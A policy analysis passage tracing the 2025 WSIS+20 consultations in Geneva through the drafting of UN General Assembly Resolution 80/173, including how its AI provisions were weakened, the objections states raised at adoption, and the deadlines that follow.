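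The clearest disagreement on 9 July was over how much of the old WSIS texts to reopen. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Overall Review multistakeholder consultation with co-facilitators* (2025), a British official said that time was short and that negotiators should avoid reopening historic disputes and language already agreed elsewhere. A speaker from Internet Society France replied that life had changed in twenty years and that some issues might need reopening. Lokaale mostly sided with the British official. He would start from agreed language, including the Compact's, and change it only where necessary. But he called the action lines an open question, because some people thought they were good enough and others wanted to update them.

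UN agencies were divided on this too. An UNCTAD representative said on 11 July that a CSTD consultation had shown it was the perfect time to "reformulate or expand" the action lines. The ITU official responsible for the skills line thought its main principles were still valid and wanted better reporting instead. One group held a session to campaign for a new line on "PeaceTech". Updating the lines would be the obvious way to add AI to them, but it would also let every government reopen anything else it disliked.

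Bruna Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, asked how the review would bring together the overlapping debates on AI governance in UNESCO, the Compact's new bodies and other parts of the UN. Janina answered that the co-facilitators could not stop processes that had already begun, so they would look for links between them under a common "umbrella". She added that nobody was keen on new instruments or more spending.

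Many requests concerned access to the negotiations. Article 19, a freedom of expression group, warned that visa problems and lack of money would keep many people away from New York. It asked for online consultations where governments and everyone else could hear one another, and for livestreams of the later negotiations. Lokaale pointed out that people from developing countries had also failed to get visas for meetings in Norway and Geneva.

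The co-facilitators met part of this request within two days. On 11 July Lokaale announced an online consultation for governments and other participants together, and said the idea had come from the audience. DotAsia (2025) lists the session for 29 July. The co-facilitators also promised to keep publishing summaries of their consultations, but did not promise to livestream the negotiations or let observers into the room. Paloma Lara Castro of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group, had reminded them that observers sat in on the talks for the UN's cybercrime convention and could follow changes to the draft.

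She also wanted the review to hold companies to the UN's principles on business and human rights, but got no specific answer. A delegate whom Lokaale identified as Iranian complained that large technology companies dominate international discussions that are supposed to be open to all on equal terms. He also raised "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions a country imposes by itself. Lokaale acknowledged the companies' advantage and said the co-facilitators would find a way to address sanctions in the document.

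Participants agreed more on the IGF. An Italian official proposed that it monitor progress on both the action lines and the Compact, using its 177 national, regional and youth groups. By 11 July Lokaale saw a consensus, "at least within the community", for making the IGF permanent and funding it reliably, but the governments that might object had yet to negotiate.

A Tunisian professor and former regulator questioned the aim of connecting everyone. He said that some places lack electricity and water, and that people there may have more urgent needs than the internet. "Maybe they're happy without Internet," he said. Neither ambassador disputed this. Lokaale said that poverty, debt and the wider economic system kept 2.6 billion people offline, and that negotiators should treat WSIS as part of the broader debate on development.

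Participants also discussed the review in daily "Knowledge Cafés". ITU's *WSIS+20 Consultation* (2025) reports that participants on 8 July wanted trustworthy AI and accountability for algorithms to be visible in every action line, along with figures that countries could compare. ITU's *Knowledge Café* (2025) records that another group, on 11 July, unanimously called for any new framework to endorse the original WSIS vision explicitly. People who attend a two-hour WSIS workshop are likely to support WSIS already, so the changes they wanted are more useful evidence than their endorsement.

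### The chair's summary

Malatsi presented his summary at the closing ceremony, within an hour of the second session with the co-facilitators, so he must have prepared most of it before the last day's discussions ended. He subtitled it "WSIS Accelerating Vision & Empowerment", a phrase that does not appear again in the summary. ITU described it in a press release as a renewed and ambitious vision. Malatsi also said he was adding to the previous chair's "WSIS Plus", without defining either term.

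Malatsi reported a strong consensus that existing forums, among which he named the WSIS Forum, the IGF and AI for Good, were "not only relevant but indispensable" and ideal for putting the Compact into practice. By listing AI for Good with two forums that have mandates from governments, he gave it a standing in the review that it had not received from any WSIS decision.

On AI, Malatsi covered bias, unrepresentative training data, copyright, jobs, deepfakes and cyberattacks. He wanted developing countries to help build AI as well as use it, and suggested WSIS could support them with training, standards and discussions of governance. Like the 2024 chair, he did not mention controlling highly capable systems or testing their safety before release.

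Malatsi's most useful proposal was to set clear targets for the action lines and create a "robust monitoring system" to track them. Sah had explained the need for such a system that afternoon. The 2003 targets do not correspond to the individual action lines, and she said that if somebody asked what twenty years of work on skills had achieved, "we can't really give concrete figures". Malatsi also wanted more facilitators to write roadmaps like those for infrastructure, skills, security and regulation. He did not propose specific targets or deadlines, or say who would measure progress.

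Malatsi also said that achievements such as the rise in the number of people online, from under 1 billion in 2005 to 5.5 billion, were "made possible through sustained engagement across the WSIS process". WSIS may well have helped, but cheaper phones and private investment in networks must account for much of the rise. Without the monitoring system he was asking for, neither he nor ITU could show how much WSIS had contributed.

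## What reached the General Assembly's resolution, and what followed

The text started as the co-facilitators' elements paper of June 2025. Lokaale and Janina then produced the first full version, the UN General Assembly's *Zero Draft* (2025), which had 148 numbered paragraphs. They revised it on 7 November and again on 3, 11 and 13 December. The Assembly adopted the final text as Resolution 80/173 on 17 December. The resolution has 127 paragraphs, and its passages on AI and the WSIS Forum are weaker than those in the zero draft.

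Much of the weakening comes from the choice of verbs. When the Assembly "decides" or "requests" something, a UN body has to act. "Reaffirms" and "welcomes" express support, while "notes" only acknowledges that something exists.

### The AI passages, draft by draft

| Version | The Compact's approach to AI | Training and research | Scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Reaffirm | Request the Secretary-General to set up a research programme and a fellowship for officials | Welcome |
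| 7 November | Reaffirm | The same | Welcome |
| 3 December | Reaffirm | Request a group of UN agencies to set up two fellowships | Welcome |
| 11 December | Reaffirm | Encourage agencies to map existing training and fill the gaps | Welcome |
| 13 December and final text | Note | Call upon the agencies' group to do so, with a fellowship for officials and research programmes | Note |

The zero draft's AI section opened with a paragraph acknowledging concerns about jobs, the environment, human rights and the reliability of information. The UN General Assembly draft of 7 November omitted that paragraph, and no later version restored it. Other parts of the resolution cover the same concerns, but mostly as problems of digital technology in general. The paragraph on work does name AI, but negotiators weakened it by cutting the November version's phrase "safeguarding employment rights and welfare".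 On the last day of debate, Brazil criticised the lack of attention to labour, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025).

The main addition, in the UN General Assembly (2025) draft of 3 December, is a paragraph encouraging partnerships that would widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. Civil society groups had complained in Geneva in 2024 that developing countries lacked computing power. On 16 December, Pakistan warned the Assembly that the growing concentration of computing power could create structural divides, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). But the new paragraph contains no specific request to the companies and countries that own the computers.

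The sharpest change came in the last week. States rejected the third revision, dated 11 December and published by UN DESA, under the silence procedure. The UN General Assembly draft of 13 December replaced "reaffirm" and "welcome" with "note" in its references to the Compact's approach to AI and to the scientific panel. The co-facilitators weakened the references to the Compact's approach to data and to the UN's new digital office in the same way, so the objections were probably aimed at the Compact as much as at AI. The United States is their most likely source, since it opposed references to both the Compact and the panel at adoption. But Argentina also rejected the Compact, and the drafts don't show who asked for which change.

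The editing also left an odd sentence in which states note "the establishment" of "the work that is under way to establish" the panel.

### What the resolution does about AI

Paragraphs 84 to 87 make up the AI section. Paragraph 84 notes the Compact's approaches to governing AI, and paragraph 85 encourages the partnerships on training and access. Paragraph 86 contains the only new task, a call for the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate, to map the UN's existing AI training, fill gaps and report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026.

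Paragraph 87 covers two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research. The Global Dialogue brings together governments and everyone else with a stake in AI, alongside existing UN meetings.

The four paragraphs include no request for governments or companies to test systems, restrict them or disclose anything about them. The UN press release *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text* (2025) describes the section only in terms of training, access to AI resources and help for small businesses.

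Paragraph 13, in the introduction, comes closer to the severe risks that panellists had discussed at AI Governance Day in 2024. In it, states recognise that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". They also recognise the need to reduce risks and "ensure human oversight of technology". Neither Geneva chair's summary went that far. But the paragraph does not name AI or specify who should oversee what. This wording did not change from the zero draft onward, so it seems nobody contested it. Lokaale had said he would start from agreed language, including the Compact's, and the wording probably came from there.

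States gave a mixed response to the 2024 chair's warning about "governance inflation". They wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" and attached the Global Dialogue to existing meetings, which should save small delegations some travel. They also cut the Secretary-General's progress report on WSIS from once a year to once every two years. But a small ministry now has to follow a scientific panel, a Global Dialogue, a working group on data and a task force on finance, in addition to everything it was already struggling with in 2024. The chair had wanted such processes to meet at the WSIS Forum and the IGF, but states chose the new Dialogue for the one AI report they requested.

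### The WSIS Forum, the IGF and the Compact

No draft proposed ending the WSIS Forum, but later drafts weakened the language about it. In the zero draft, states were to "applaud" ITU and its partners for creating a "central platform" that also reviewed the action lines each year. By 7 November, the text called the Forum an "important platform" and no longer included its role in the annual review. By 3 December, states were to "acknowledge" the agencies' work. The same draft added praise for ITU's WSIS prizes, possibly to make up for the weaker wording.

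The zero draft already made the IGF permanent, and the December drafts added a secretariat in UN DESA with "appropriate staffing and resources". Just before the adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that the IGF provisions would cost about $1.4 million, mostly for UN DESA and including six posts there, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) for 17 December. The official added that the UN would need enough cash to carry them out. The statement listed no funding for the WSIS Forum or the AI fellowship.

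Governments still disagreed about who should run the internet. According to Digital Watch's summary of 16 December, *Morning session* (2025), Russia called the current model "unjust and geopolitically vulnerable" and wanted a body such as the UN in charge, while Germany warned against centralised state control. The Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of developing countries, wanted part of the IGF set aside for dialogue among governments. The draft of 13 December included such a "segment", also open to everyone else. The final text has only "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", and the G77 regretted the change.

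On the Compact, the zero draft came close to what ministers had requested in July. Under that draft, UNGIS would write a road map to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture, and CSTD would review progress on both the Compact and WSIS. In the final version, the road map should "strengthen coherence" between the two processes, and CSTD's review covers only WSIS.

ITU kept the secretariat of UNGIS, whose chair now rotates every year. The Assembly also invited ITU to set up a task force, within existing resources, to study how to pay for digital development in poorer countries. ITU had hoped to coordinate work on AI but did not get that role.

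### Objections at adoption

Nobody called a vote, but several governments used their statements to list what they did not accept.

| Government | Main objections |
|---|---|
| United States | References to the Compact and the scientific panel; the AI fellowship and research programmes; language on disinformation, gender and climate |
| Argentina | The 2030 Agenda, the Compact, and language on gender and disinformation |
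| Russia | Passages on "information integrity"; a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| Iran | The human rights section; references to gender and reproductive health |
| Saudi Arabia | References to gender-based violence and reproductive health; the undefined term "community networks" |
| Israel | The mention of countries "under foreign occupation" |
| Ukraine | The paragraph against unilateral economic measures |

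Only the United States singled out the AI provisions. Its delegate called the fellowship "more bureaucracy", while India's delegate thought it could be a "game-changer" for developing countries.

The G77 joined the consensus but was unhappy with the result. It had wanted stronger commitments on finance and reports on how AI affects employment. It also wanted the text to include "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that countries share a problem but should not bear the burden of solving it equally. India called the omission a "dangerous precedent".

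By December, the G77, India, Israel and Iran had all complained that the final negotiations lacked transparency. Civil society groups had been asking for open negotiations since March.

### Geneva's requests and the result

| Request in Geneva | Resolution 80/173 | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the WSIS Forum every year | Paragraph 110 calls for this | Yes |
| Make the IGF permanent, with reliable funding | Paragraph 99 makes it permanent; 103 invites a funding proposal | Yes, with the funding unsettled |
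| Align the Compact with WSIS | Paragraphs 106, 120 and 122 ask for coherence and a joint road map | Partly |
| Set targets for the action lines and monitor them | Paragraph 113 requests road maps with "potential targets, indicators and metrics" | Largely |
| Hold companies to the UN's principles on business and human rights | Paragraph 71 calls on companies to apply them | Yes, without enforcement |
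| Address sanctions | Paragraph 52 urges states to avoid economic measures that break international law | Partly |
| Rewrite or expand the action lines | Paragraphs 18 and 111 reaffirm the existing framework | No |
| Use ITU to coordinate work on AI | Paragraphs 84 to 87 do not mention ITU | No |
| Use AI for Good to help carry out the Compact | The resolution never names AI for Good | No |
| Regulate against AI-powered cyberattacks | The security section does not mention AI | No |
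| Create a youth programme, a fund and permanent seats | Paragraph 3 lists youth among the participants | Hardly |

The resolution did not rewrite the action lines. Some people in Geneva had wanted a rewrite and others had opposed one. ITU can still work on AI through the inter-agency group, but the ministers had asked for more than that.

The resolution also leaves out the 2024 chair's concern about communities missing from AI training data. The International Organisation of La Francophonie, which represents French-speaking countries, raised the point again in New York, telling the Assembly that more than 80 per cent of AI training data comes from a single language. Paragraph 28 supports content in many languages but does not link this to AI.

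### How much of this was Geneva's doing?

In the resolution's preamble, the UN General Assembly lists the July 2025 event among the inputs the review built on, which also include CSTD's twenty-year report, the IGF meeting in Norway and UNESCO's consultations. It does not list the May 2024 event separately, but it uses that event's name, "WSIS+20 Forum High-level Event", for the July meeting, perhaps by mistake.

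Being on the list does not show that an event changed the text, because many people took the same requests to several of these meetings and also sent them to New York in writing. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, wrote in *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025) that it had "actively contributed" to the outcome. Its evidence is that it submitted a declaration by its ministers.

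The drafts are a better guide to what influenced the resolution. One set of line edits to the zero draft, which UN DESA published, includes a new preamble clause on states' "sovereign right" to set national rules for internet use, but that phrase is not in the resolution. The same edits put more emphasis on the UN Charter, and the paragraph on international law has mentioned the Charter since November. The edits may have had some influence on that paragraph, though several governments could easily have asked for the same change.

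The road maps are the strongest evidence that the Geneva meetings influenced the text. On 11 July, while the co-facilitators were in Geneva, Malatsi asked for targets, monitoring and more road maps. All three appear together in the zero draft, the next full text the co-facilitators wrote. His request probably helped, although anyone who had tried to measure twenty years of progress on WSIS could have suggested the same measures.

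The evidence is weaker for the other successes. The Assembly had already asked for an annual Forum in 2015, so renewing it was the easy choice. Support for a permanent IGF was widespread, and the IGF had held its own meeting in Norway about two weeks before the July event. Paragraph 122, on coherence with the Compact, cites ECOSOC's recommendations and builds on the UNGIS matrix. Some of the agencies behind the Geneva events also belong to UNGIS, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the events.

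The Geneva events seem to have had little influence on what the resolution says about AI. Its main AI paragraphs rely on the Compact and the bodies that came out of it, and the most distinctive requests made in Geneva are missing. The July event's best-documented effect was procedural, namely the joint online consultation.

### What fell due in 2026, and what comes next

The resolution set a series of deadlines, starting within months of its adoption.

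| When | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2026 | UNGIS presents the joint road map for WSIS and the Compact to CSTD |
| 2026 | The inter-agency group reports on AI training at the first Global Dialogue |
| By September 2026 | The Secretary-General proposes how to fund the IGF |
| 2027 | CSTD receives the road maps for the action lines, a review of indicators and the task force's findings on finance |
| 2027 | The Assembly reviews the Compact |
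| 2030 | The resolution feeds into the Assembly's review of the 2030 Agenda |
| 2035 | The Assembly holds the next overall review of WSIS |

ITU scheduled the 2026 WSIS Forum for 6 to 9 July. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Bangladesh's delegate had predicted that WSIS, the Compact, the Pact for the Future and AI for Good would intersect within seven months, and wanted governments to use the overlap to work towards a common standard.

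The deadlines show only what UN bodies were supposed to deliver, and several tasks received no new funding. UNGIS had to write the joint road map "within existing mandates and resources", and the AI group had to use existing UN capacities for the fellowship.

The 2027 deadlines matter most for the action lines. Facilitators have to link each line to the Sustainable Development Goals and the Compact, and they can use this to add commitments on AI without asking governments to renegotiate the lines. But paragraph 113 requires only "potential" targets. A facilitator could meet the deadline with a road map that sets no firm numerical targets, which would leave CSTD little to measure before the 2035 review.
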